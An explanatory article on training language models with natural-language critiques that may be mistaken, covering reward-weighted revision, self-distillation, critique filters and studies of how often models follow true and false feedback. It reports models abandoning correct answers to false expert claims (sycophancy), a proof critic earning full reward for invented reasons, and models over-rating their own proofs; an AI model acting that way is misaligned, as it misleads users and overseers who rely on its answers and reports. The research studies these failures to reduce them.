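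*A*ᵢ = *R*(*x₀*, *y₁*ⁱ) − (1/*N*) Σⱼ *R*(*x₀*, *y₀*ʲ)

where *R* is the reward for the result. The weight is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a quarter of the first attempts were right, then

- a correct revision has a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- a revision spoiled by a mistaken critique has a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

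The model learns to avoid the spoiled revision. ILF's selection rule for summaries would instead favour it because it follows the critique. A filter that keeps only correct revisions would give it a weight of zero, but Song and colleagues found that such a filter worked worse than their formula.

This protection is weakest on tasks where the model's first attempts mostly fail. If they all failed, their average reward is zero, and a spoiled revision gets a weight of zero. If 90% succeeded, it gets a weight of −0.9. The formula also depends on a reward that doesn't repeat the critic's mistake. For creative writing, Song and colleagues used a model as the judge. If that judge made the same mistake as the critic, the spoiled revision would get a positive weight.

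The feedback-modelling variant also trains the model to predict the critiques, by minimising −log π(*c* | *x*, *y*) for every critique *c*, with no weighting by reward. As in critique fine-tuning, the model is trained to reproduce false critiques as much as true ones. The reward still corrects the model's answers, so false critiques immediately affect how it criticises rather than how it solves problems. But Song and colleagues also let the trained model criticise and revise its own work for several rounds before giving a final answer, and mistakes learned from critics could reappear during those rounds.

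Both variants worked well with critiques from a much larger model. On a set of logic puzzles, training on rewards alone reached 37.3%, the self-distillation variant 80.2% and the feedback-modelling variant 88.0%. The researchers didn't report how many critiques were wrong, and they didn't add false ones, so the difference in protection follows from the formulas but has not yet been tested.

### A better teacher can make a student worse

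Critiques that help on average may still not improve the model that learns from them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove this for SDPO's form of the divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), with an example in which a model chooses between three answers. The first two columns of probabilities in the table come from their paper. The last two apply their update formulas with a step size of 0.1, for SDPO's divergence and for cross-entropy, which they recommend as an alternative.

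| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a step with SDPO's divergence | Student after a step with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher is better than the student, but a step towards it with SDPO's divergence makes the student worse. The student gives the mediocre answer nine times the probability that the teacher does, and the update depends mainly on this large ratio. It moves probability away from the mediocre answer, mostly to the bad one. A critique could create such a teacher by recommending the best answer but criticizing the mediocre one too harshly.

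Cross-entropy moves the student straight towards the teacher's probabilities. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a small step in that direction changes the student's average reward by the step size times the difference between the teacher's average reward and the student's. Radevski and colleagues used the divergence KL(*q* ‖ *p*), which has the same gradient as cross-entropy when the teacher is fixed. They therefore found tolerance in a safer form of self-distillation than SDPO's original.

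The guarantee works in both directions, because a student that moves straight towards a worse teacher gets worse. Suppose that valid critiques raise the teacher's success rate by 10 points above the student's, and mistaken ones lower it by 30 points. With an error fraction of ε, the average difference is

(1 − ε) × 10 − ε × 30 = 10 − 40ε

In this invented case, small steps with cross-entropy help on average only if fewer than 25% of the critiques are mistaken. ε and the teacher's average success aren't enough to calculate a threshold for SDPO's divergence, because the result also depends on which answers the critiques make less probable.

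## Do more capable models filter out bad critiques or amplify them?

The damage from mistaken critiques depends on how often the model follows them, which changes as models become more capable. In most recent tests, larger and newer models act on valid feedback more often and accept false claims less often. But this resistance depends heavily on the model's existing knowledge. On the hardest questions in one large test, models accepted false suggestions about as readily as true ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from showing models a claim and recording the reply, not from training them on it.

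### Benefit, damage and break-even

As before, *g* and *b* are the chances that a revision obeys a valid critique and a mistaken one. If obeying a valid critique improves the output by *G* on average and obeying a mistaken one worsens it by *L*, the average net benefit per critique is

(1 − ε)*gG* − ε*bL*

Setting this to zero gives the error fraction above which critiques do more harm than good:

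break-even ε = *gG* ÷ (*gG* + *bL*)

The table compares three invented models, with *G* and *L* both equal to 1 and one critique in five mistaken.

| Model | *g* | *b* | Benefit from valid critiques | Damage from mistaken ones | Net benefit | Break-even ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 50% |
| Capable and obedient | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 50% |
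| Capable and discerning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 82% |

The obedient model gets more than twice the net benefit of the weak one, and it also absorbs more than twice as many errors. A developer who tracks only average quality would see the improvement and could easily miss the errors.

The break-even point depends on the ratio of *g* to *b*, so raising both by the same factor doesn't move it. Obedience makes good critiques more useful and bad ones more harmful. If 60% of the critiques were wrong, the weak model would lose 0.08 per critique and the obedient model 0.18, while the discerning model would still gain 0.24.

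The break-even point also depends on the sizes of *G* and *L*. A valid critique can improve a nearly faultless draft only slightly, but a mistaken one can still spoil it. If *L* is three times *G*, the break-even point falls to 25% for the weak and obedient models and to 60% for the discerning one. Capable models write better drafts, so *L* probably grows relative to *G* as models improve. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests revision over several rounds of feedback, points to another limit on *G*. Some revisions made every requested change but still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous version had met.

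### Following valid critiques

The word-deletion test by Scheurer and colleagues is the clearest early evidence that *g* grows with size. The largest version of GPT-3 complied far more often than the smaller ones. OpenAI's instruction-tuned versions showed much the same pattern, rising from 1.6% for the smallest to 35.8% for the largest, so size mattered much more here than instruction tuning.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reports less clear-cut results. It asked 19 models to revise short texts up to eight times to meet requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining violation, so the feedback was always correct and complete.

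Among the Qwen3 models that use all their parameters for every token, average success rose steadily with size, from 17.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 56.0% at 32 billion. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, reached 99.8%. But Llama 3.1 did slightly better with 8 billion parameters (75.8%) than with 70 billion (72.6%). Differences in training can evidently outweigh differences in size, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and the larger Qwen3 14B only 15.8% when both revised the same Qwen3 14B drafts to an exact length.

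Those success rates depend on whether a model keeps revising over eight rounds as well as how closely it follows the feedback in each one. In single revisions, larger Qwen3 models did not come consistently closer to the requested change. Qwen3 32B, for example, could cut too many words when told to delete some and add too few when told to add some. ILF trains on refinements written after a single critique, so the single-revision results are more relevant to it.

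Feedback on reasoning is harder to use than a word count. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Claude models on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without giving the answer away. This could continue for up to ten rounds.

Every model improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds, and then levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the valid feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of that level on the AIME competition problems. Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 never fixed and attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the test, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. These are percentages of the remaining errors, which can number only a handful on a 30-question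 test like AIME.

The cause of this resistance is unclear. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options even after being told those options were wrong. The researchers found no link between resistance and the model's initial confidence, its likely familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Forcing a model to avoid its earlier wrong answers helped, but did not close the gap.

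A low *b* is therefore not enough to show that a model can tell valid critiques from mistaken ones. A model that responds little to any critique is harmed less by the mistaken ones, but it also benefits less from the valid ones.

### Resisting false claims

Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. On a medical question, for example, the claim came from a self-described experienced physician who was confident that a wrong option was right. Their follow rate counts every answer that matches the false claim, including mistakes the model had already made without it. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is closer to *b*. It gives the share of initially correct answers that the model changed to the expert's false one.

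| Model | Answers matching the false claim | Correct answers abandoned for it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 36% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 52% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | under 1% |

Larger models resisted the false claim better in both open families, but size and knowledge do not fully explain resistance. Without the false claim, GPT-4 answered 72% of the questions correctly, more than any of the open models in the table, yet it gave in more often than all but the smallest of them. GPT-4.1 was only six points more accurate than GPT-4 and almost never gave in. Something in its training other than general knowledge must have made it more resistant, though the experiment cannot show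 what.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate two reasons why a model might hold on to a correct answer. It may favour the truth strongly to begin with, or pressure may have little effect on it. They gave 56 open models a choice between a true answer and a false one, and measured how strongly each model favoured the truth:

margin = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

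A false claim lowers the model's margin, which is the log-odds it gives the true answer, and the model changes its answer if the margin falls below zero. A model with a margin of 2 gives the true answer a probability of 88%. A claim that lowers the margin by 3 leaves it at −1, or 27%, and the model switches. If the margin starts at 4, the same claim leaves it at 1, or 73%, and the model keeps its answer. A larger model could therefore be more robust because its margins are larger, even if false claims lower them by just as much.

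The researchers compared the smallest and largest models in each family. Among models trained to follow instructions, the typical margin grew by 7.68 units with size, and pressure had somewhat less effect on the larger model. Among base models, which have not had this training, the margin grew by 2.88 units, and pressure had slightly more effect on the larger model. Larger instruction-trained models also gave in less often, but base models showed no clear trend with size.

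Instruction training helped in 17 of 23 pairs of otherwise matching models and cut the overall rate of giving in from 23.3% to 16.3%. Five of the six exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer. In ILF, an instruction-trained model usually writes the refinements, so the more favourable trend should apply as long as that model isn't too small.

A large margin could also make a model resist valid critiques, if the model becomes as sure of its mistakes as it is of its correct answers. De Marez and colleagues could not observe this, because they kept only questions on which the model already favoured the truth.

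### Measuring both rates together

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured close equivalents of *g* and *b* on the same models. They gave 14 models about 42,600 short factual questions, each one alone, with a correct suggestion from the user and with an incorrect one. On average across topics, a correct suggestion fixed 52.8% of the answers that a model had got wrong by itself. An incorrect suggestion spoiled 19.5% of the answers it had got right. If a repaired answer is worth as much as a spoiled one costs, the break-even error fraction is

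0.528 ÷ (0.528 + 0.195) = 73%

Larger models abandoned correct answers less often, and in most model families they also accepted correct suggestions more often. Both trends raise the break-even point, but most of the improvement came below about ten billion parameters.

Results differ sharply between easy and hard questions, which the averages combine. A question's difficulty depends on how many of three reference models could answer it. The table shows three of the nine topics, and the break-even points are calculated from the paper's rates.

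| Topic | Difficulty | Wrong answers fixed by a correct suggestion | Right answers spoiled by an incorrect one | Break-even ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | All three reference models right | 63.7% | 10.7% | 86% |
| Geography | None right | 43.3% | 43.2% | 50% |
| History | All three right | 57.2% | 9.1% | 86% |
| History | None right | 31.3% | 41.5% | 43% |
| Science and technology | All three right | 51.6% | 10.9% | 83% |
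| Science and technology | None right | 39.0% | 47.2% | 45% |

On easy questions, the models behaved like the discerning model in the invented example. On hard ones, they followed false suggestions at least as often as true ones. Some of their right answers to hard questions were probably lucky guesses, which gave them little basis for rejecting a false suggestion. But a model will also be guessing when it works at the limit of its knowledge, which is where it will most need outside criticism.

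A more capable model can recognise bad critiques on more questions, because some that were hard become easy for it. On questions that are still too hard, the experiment gives no reason to expect that it will tell valid critiques from mistaken ones. Developers tend to use stronger models for harder work, so the share of critiques that a model can check for itself may not rise.

The wording of the suggestion also mattered, and it tended to move both rates in the same direction. Saying "we think" the answer is something, where "we" included the model, led to the most repaired answers and the most spoiled ones. Saying "I am not very sure" had the least influence, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Asking critics to sound less certain would therefore reduce the harm from their mistakes but also lose some valid corrections. It would improve the balance only if critics knew when they were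 likely to be wrong and hedged more in those cases.

In these tests, a model can follow a false claim just by repeating the answer the user supplied. Following a critique of a proof or a program takes skill, so a weak model may accept bad advice but fail to carry it out. For long tasks, *b* could therefore rise with capability at first, as models become able to carry out mistaken critiques, even while they get better at recognising false facts.

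### Results that go against the trend

In some older model families, larger models were easier to sway. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, replied to models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. Among first-generation Qwen models, the 7-billion-parameter version kept 55.1% of its correct answers, the 14-billion version 43.4% and the 72-billion version 42.8%. Llama-2 models kept only about a fifth of theirs, with no consistent change between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

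The challenge lowered the largest Qwen model's accuracy by 25 points, from 67.8% to 43.1%, and the smallest model's by only 9. Part of this gap comes from the critic rather than the model. A critic who objects to every answer is wrong whenever the answer is right, so the critic's error rate equals the model's accuracy and rises as the model improves.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, uses this relationship to predict when a challenge will help. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects afterwards and *k* the share of its right answers that it abandons, then

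change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

This is the net benefit formula with *a* in place of ε and equal values for *G* and *L*. A challenge helps only if the model's accuracy is below a break-even point of *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B was 85.9% accurate, below its break-even point of 93.2%, and being challenged raised its accuracy by 3.9 points. OLMo-2 7B was 76.6% accurate, above its break-even point of 74.2%, and being challenged lowered its accuracy by an estimated 1.2 points, although the margin of error includes zero.

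Lee tested newer Qwen models with the same sentence that Chen, Huang and colleagues used. When allowed a full reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers to general-knowledge questions and Qwen3-8B abandoned 12.6%. The early Qwen models had abandoned 45% or more. The two studies used different questions and answer formats, but the gap is large. The earlier rise with size probably came from how developers trained those models, not from a general effect of scale.

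A result in *AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026) looks like a more serious exception. Wang and Mahjoubfar used a guessing game to test models that handle images. The model sees a gallery of similar dresses and asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find the one the user has secretly chosen. They took games that a model had won on sound evidence, flipped one of the user's replies at random and let the model continue from there. A false reply closely resembles a mistaken critique, because the model has to notice that it conflicts with the other evidence.

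Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters still found the right dress in 59.1% of these games, averaged over five levels of difficulty. Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters did so in only 37.4%. Several features of the test make this weak evidence that larger models are more gullible:

- The researchers disrupted only games that each model had originally won, so the two models faced different games.
- In ordinary play, Qwen3.5 used up all 20 questions without guessing in 29% to 55% of games. It may have recognised some false replies and then run out of questions.
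- Qwen3.5 uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, whereas Gemma 4 31B uses all of its own.

Ranking the five models by the parameters they use for each token turns the exception into a regular trend.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Recovered from one false reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 billion | 22 billion | 51.5% |
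| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 37.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 33.8% |
| Step3-VL | 10 billion | 10 billion | 29.9% |

This could be a coincidence, since the comparison covers five models from three developers. But it mainly shows that total size is a poor measure of capability, because Gemma 4 31B was also the best of the five at the undisturbed game on most levels.

### Does reasoning change the follow rates?

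Letting a model write more before its final answer seems to raise *g* more reliably than it lowers *b*. Lee varied how much a model could write between the challenge and its final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers to general-knowledge questions and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. For Qwen3-8B, corrections rose from 21.8% to 43.1%, while the share of right answers abandoned hardly changed. The short limit therefore greatly understated the models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

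Seo and colleagues asked models for a word or phrase without any reasoning, and De Marez and colleagues measured the probabilities of an immediate answer. So models that write out their reasoning before revising may have a better ratio of *g* to *b* than these experiments suggest.

Lee switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the effect came from longer ordinary replies and not from reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for working through problems at length. Evidence about such training is mixed. In the test by Celebi and colleagues, the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast matched the false claim 8% of the time, compared with 33% for the non-reasoning version. The reasoning version was also more accurate without any pressure (91% against 74%), so it probably favored its correct answers by larger margins.

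Extended reasoning did not eliminate resistance to valid feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 with and without it, and in both cases persistent errors came mainly from failure to use good feedback. In the dress game, turning on reasoning lowered Gemma 4 31B's recovery rate from 54.5% to 50.0% at the one difficulty level where Wang and Mahjoubfar tried it. That comparison is based on a few dozen games, and the model had won different games in the two settings. None of these experiments changed only a model's reasoning training, so the effect of such training on *g* and *b* is still unknown.

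### From showing a false claim to training on it

Answering this question directly would require training several sizes of one model on critiques with several known error rates. Tan and colleagues varied the share of misleading comments but used a single small model. The fine-tuning experiments with wrong labels varied both model size and the share of errors, but their three models came from different developers, and the middle-sized model's performance dropped most when 40% of the labels were wrong.

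Follow rates carry over most directly to ILF, where *b* determines how often a refinement contains the critic's mistake before the selection step.

In self-distillation, a mistaken critique can do harm even if the model resists it, because training copies the change in probabilities and not just the final answer. Suppose a model has a margin of 4 in favour of the truth, and a mistaken critique pushes it down to 2.5. The probability of the true answer falls only from 98% to 92%, so a test of follow rates would count the model as resisting. But if training moves the model all the way to the new probabilities, and critics repeat the mistake and push the margin down by the same amount each time, the probability falls to 73% in the next round and 38% in the one after. This calculation is hypothetical, and real training steps are usually smaller. It suggests that the size of the push, which De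 Marez and colleagues measured separately, may predict harm from self-distillation better than *b* does.

Training can also change the follow rates. Chen, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of Llama-2-13B on conversations in which an assistant defended its correct answers and revised its wrong ones. After training, the model kept 86.7% of its correct answers when challenged, up from 18.9%. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from about 41% to 13%. Some of the original corrections must have been luck, since a model that changes most of its answers will sometimes get one right. Even so, the model learned to keep its answers much better than it learned when to change them.

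Lee found a similar trade-off by altering a model's internal activity instead of its weights. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, one adjustment stopped it from abandoning any correct answers but also cut its corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not change. Applying the adjustment only when the first answer was right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but that requires knowing which answers are right. Using Lee's best automatic estimate of which answers were right raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

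## How can mistaken critiques be caught before or during training?

Models do not reliably recognise bad critiques of work that is hard for them, so developers need other checks. They can check the critiques before training, the refinements based on those critiques, or the updates to the model during training. Most checks are better at catching critiques that invent faults than critiques that overlook them. The strongest checks need a known right answer, which developers often lack for the work they most want humans to critique.

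### Asking several critics

One safeguard is to collect several critiques of each output and keep only the points critics agree on. This works better for yes-or-no verdicts than for free-form criticism, because two critics can make different points and both be right. Human reviewers of the same scientific paper seldom make the same point, so keeping only repeated points would discard most of the valid ones.

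A better check is to show each critic's points to a second reader and ask whether they are right. The second reader will often notice a sentence the critic misread or a bad fix, and may add a fault the critic missed. This method won't catch a misconception both readers share, and it requires at least one more careful reading of every output.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, built a version of this with models as critics. They called it MultiCritique and published it at a conference in 2025. Their concern was that developers fine-tuned new critics on the critiques of a single model, and so passed that model's errors on. The procedure has three steps:

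1. GPT-4 and three other models each list the flaws in an answer, with a location, a description and a suggested fix for each. They do not see each other's lists, because in early tests one model's opinion easily swayed the others.
2. GPT-4 reads all four lists and sorts every claimed flaw into one of seven categories. One is for sound points. The others include criticising a sentence that has nothing wrong with it and proposing a fix that introduces a new problem.
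3. GPT-4 merges the sound points into a single critique and corrects or drops the rest.

Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on 32,100 of these critiques raised its score from 3.73 to 5.71 out of 10 on CriticEval, where GPT-4 grades critiques. Most of that gain seems to come from training on any critiques rather than from combining them. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the combined critiques scored 5.17, while models trained on a single critic's work scored between 4.84 and 5.07. The advantage of combining was clearer in mathematics and programming, where other models used the trained models' critiques to revise flawed answers. They got 20.9% of the revisions right using critiques from the model trained on combined critiques, and 19.0% using those from the best model trained on a single critic's work.

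In Lan and colleagues' method, GPT-4 was the critic, sorter, editor and grader, so an error it makes consistently could pass every stage and even raise the final score. But they paid only about $0.29 per finished critique, compared with their estimate of about $8 for a human one.

### Estimating the error fraction from a sample

Before deciding how much checking to pay for, a developer can ask experts to judge a random sample of the critiques. If they find 20 mistaken critiques in 100, the best estimate of ε is 20%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of

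(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, this is (0.219 ± 0.081) ÷ 1.038, or roughly 13% to 29%. A set of 5,000 critiques could therefore contain about 670 to 1,440 mistaken ones.

That interval may be too wide to act on, because it includes 25%, the break-even point for an obedient model when mistaken critiques do three times as much harm as valid ones do good. If experts found 80 mistaken critiques in a sample of 400, the interval would narrow to between 16% and 24%, just below the break-even point. Halving the width takes about four times as much expert time.

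The formula allows for chance but not for mistakes by the experts. Suppose they wrongly reject 5% of valid critiques and wrongly approve 20% of mistaken ones. If the true ε is 5%, they will on average report

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%

A larger sample doesn't correct this. The lower the true ε, the more the experts' false alarms distort the estimate.

Experts also have to inspect the output as well as the critique, or they will approve every "nothing to change" critique that overlooks a real fault. Sorting the results by type of input takes little extra work and can reveal a shared misconception, such as one wrong rule that makes every critique of slanted camera shots wrong. Checking the sample removes almost no mistakes from the data, but it shows whether a filter is worth building and which types of input it should target.

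### Checking each claim

A model can check every critique at far lower cost than experts can, but less reliably. Ryu and colleagues asked eight leading models of 2025 to find the misinformed points in human peer reviews, and the models' F1 scores were between 0.4 and 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged points that were misinformed with the share of misinformed points that the model flagged, and a perfect checker scores 1. Splitting a criticism into its premises and checking each one brought the models closer to the experts.

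Checking critiques is easier when experts have already done part of the work. For *PremiseCheck*, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.5 use existing expert annotations to label which comments contained factual errors. Two of the researchers rechecked 178 comments and agreed well with the model (kappas of 0.76 and 0.77). The models that Ryu and colleagues tested reached only 0.3 to 0.4 against human experts, though they were also older.

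Checking only the critic's verdict is not enough. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to criticise mathematical proofs and rewarded it for giving each proof the same mark as an expert. But the critic could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low mark for an invented reason. So they had experts rate the critiques too, and trained a second model on those ratings to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the mark. Multiplying the critic's reward by the second model's rating raised the average quality of its critiques, as scored by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96, without making its marks less accurate. Critiques that exploit the second model's blind spots could account for part of that rise.

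Shao and colleagues later used both models to label new proofs, and this approach also reduces overlooked faults. They generate many critiques of each proof, and then several checks of every critique that reports a fault. Suppose each critique has a 30% chance of finding a subtle fault. Eight independent critiques then have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But if each critique also has a 10% chance of reporting a fault that doesn't exist, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight will do so, so the checks are necessary. A critique counts only if a majority of its checks confirm it, and the researchers discard doubtful proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It takes a lot of computing, since eight critiques with eight checks each would require up to 72 model runs per proof.

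Critiques are easier to check if the critic has to supply the evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires critics to attach a witness to each claim, such as a counterexample, a failing test or two lines that contradict each other. A critique is valid if a given verifier upholds the claim with a given amount of effort. A critic of the boyfriend summary would have to quote the line in which he admits the visit, and no such line exists. This rule helps filter out invented faults but doesn't reveal faults that the critic never mentions. It also excludes some sound criticism, because a critic may be right that an explanation is confusing without being able to prove it.

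### What a filter throws away

Suppose 200 of 1,000 critiques are wrong, and a checker rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 15% of the valid ones. It removes 140 wrong critiques and leaves 60. It also discards 120 valid ones and leaves 680. The share of wrong critiques falls from 20% to

60 ÷ 740 = 8.1%

The developer loses fewer than one valid critique for each wrong one removed. This ratio gets worse when the critics are better. If only 50 of the 1,000 critiques are wrong, the same checker removes 35 of them and about 142 valid ones, or about four valid critiques for each wrong one.

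The averages can also hide which critiques the checker discards. A model that checks critiques against what it has already learned will tend to reject those that conflict with it, including valid corrections of its most confident errors. The table shows an invented but plausible split of the 1,000 critiques between familiar and hard questions. On familiar questions, the checker rejects 95% of wrong critiques and 5% of valid ones. On hard questions, it does no better than chance and rejects 45% of both.

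| Questions | Valid before | Wrong before | Valid kept | Wrong kept | Share wrong after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 600 | 100 | 570 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Hard | 200 | 100 | 110 | 55 | 33% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 680 | 60 | 8.1% |

The totals are the same as before, but on hard questions a third of the critiques are still wrong, the same share as without the filter, and the filter has removed nearly half of the valid corrections. It works best on the questions where the model needed the least help. Nobody seems to have measured how closely real filters fit this pattern, but Seo and colleagues found that models accept true and false suggestions about equally often on the hardest questions, which suggests that some real filters fit it.

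Filters based on results have a similar bias. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* keeps a critique only if the model's revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness. This discards valid critiques of problems that the model still can't solve, so the training data favours problems it could already nearly solve. Unit-test selection in ILF dropped 50 of 128 programming tasks for the same reason.

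A developer can recover some of the valid critiques that were rejected by sending all rejected critiques to experts instead of deleting them. In the example, the experts would read 260 critiques, of which 120 are valid. If that is too many, they can start with the hard questions, which account for 90 of the 120 valid critiques.

### Checking the refinement

Mistaken critiques that pass these checks can still be harmless if the developer rejects the refinements they lead to. The original ILF selector is poorly suited to this because it favours refinements that follow the critique. A better judge would see only the post and the original and refined summaries, in random order, and choose the more accurate and complete summary. If the critique was "say that he admitted it" but he denied it in the post, this judge can notice the denial and prefer the original summary.

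A blind comparison should catch most invented faults and wrong fixes that the source material contradicts. It is less likely to catch a critique that names the wrong fault, because a refinement that reads more smoothly but still leaves out the denial may win and become the training target. When the refinement is no better, the developer can train on the original instead, but the original may have a real fault. Dropping the example is safer unless someone has confirmed that the original is good.

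Lan and colleagues tested a related check when further training their critic with reinforcement learning, which required pairs of better and worse critiques of the same answer. GPT-4 had sorted the critiques into pairs but made some errors. So they had four small models write eight revisions each from every critique, and kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. Reinforcement learning raised the critique quality score from 5.71 to 6.07 with this filter, but lowered it to 4.84 without it. The other three measures changed much less, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and generating 32 revisions per critique takes a lot of computing.

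The refining model could also reject a critique and give its reasons. A person could confirm a reason such as "The post says that he denied it" in a few seconds. But the model would be judging criticism of its own work. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate critic easily found flaws. They countered this by making about a quarter of the reward depend on the accuracy of the self-assessment.

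Telling a model to be sceptical can make its answers worse. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) added the sentence "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to eight ways of prompting a model, and all eight got worse. One lost 76% of its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The instruction applied to every question, so the models also changed sound answers. A separate monitor that read the finished answer avoided this problem. These experiments involved no training and no outside critic, but they suggest that one model should decide whether to accept a critique and another should rewrite the answer.

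### Filtering the critic's list during distillation

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) describes a training method in which a student rewrites failed solutions from the last error in a teacher's critique. The method includes several filters.

- Only wrong or unfinished solutions go to the critic, so it never has the chance to find fault with a correct answer.
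- The critic sees the reference answer. For each error it must quote the faulty sentence word for word and explain what to do instead.
- Its instructions exclude detours, untidy notation and attempts that the student later abandoned. If it finds no real error it must report none, because "a wrong location is worse than none".
- A program deletes incomplete entries. If nothing is left, the solution gets ordinary distillation without a critique.

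The program checks only the form of an entry, not whether it is true. When the critic worked without the reference answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed proved real. Those include errors carried over from an earlier step and restatements of a wrong result, so the share of original errors was lower. The judge, a separate model that could see the answer, did not look for errors the critic had missed.

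The table shows how the content of the feedback affected the student's average score on six mathematics tests. Differences below about half a point could be due to chance.

| Feedback during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critique and reference answer | 54.6% |
| Critique only | 53.7% |
| Generic comment that the solution contains errors | 53.1% |
| Ordinary distillation, no rewriting | 50.2% |

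The critique on its own was barely better than a generic comment, which may be one reason false entries did so little harm. But the generic version still used the critic's list to decide where the student should start again, so it kept the information about where the errors were. In the "critique only" test, the researchers hid the reference answer from the student and from the teacher's scoring, but the critic still had it. They did not train a student on critiques from a critic that didn't know the answer, which is the usual position of a human critic on hard work.

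The score was 53.7% with the critic's full list of errors and 51.6% with only the first error, although the shorter list also made the student restart from an earlier point. A stricter filter could therefore lose more by missing real errors than it gains by removing false ones.

Late in training, each step took about 870 seconds instead of 560, but the student reached its best validation score in half as many steps, and total computing was 42% of what ordinary distillation used. The method also requires a reference answer for every problem, which is harder to provide than the extra computing per step.

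### Adding a reward for correct answers

Critique-GRPO, first released in 2025, lets a model learn from critiques but uses correctness to decide what the model learns. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. The model makes seven attempts at a problem. If all of them fail, it receives critiques and writes refinements. One refinement is added to the group, a correct one if there is any. Training then makes each of the eight texts more or less probable, depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

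If the refinement is correct, the average reward is 1/8, so the refinement gets +0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125. If a mistaken critique has spoiled the refinement, all eight rewards and adjustments are zero, so the model misses a chance to learn but learns nothing false. By contrast, the reward-weighted revisions of Song, Chen and colleagues can push the model away from a spoiled revision. Neither method catches bad reasoning that ends in the right answer.

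Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1% on eight reasoning tests when trained with critiques by GPT-4o, compared with 42.7% for the best method that used rewards alone. Telling the model only that its solution was incorrect gave 44.6%, so a good part of the gain did not require an explanation. Training with critiques took about 2% more computing time than the standard reward-only method.

Giving priority to correct refinements, instead of choosing one at random, raised the score from 43.3% to 44.0%. The small difference makes sense because the reward already prevents the model from learning a wrong refinement. Also giving more weight to correct text that the model would rarely write added 3.1 points.

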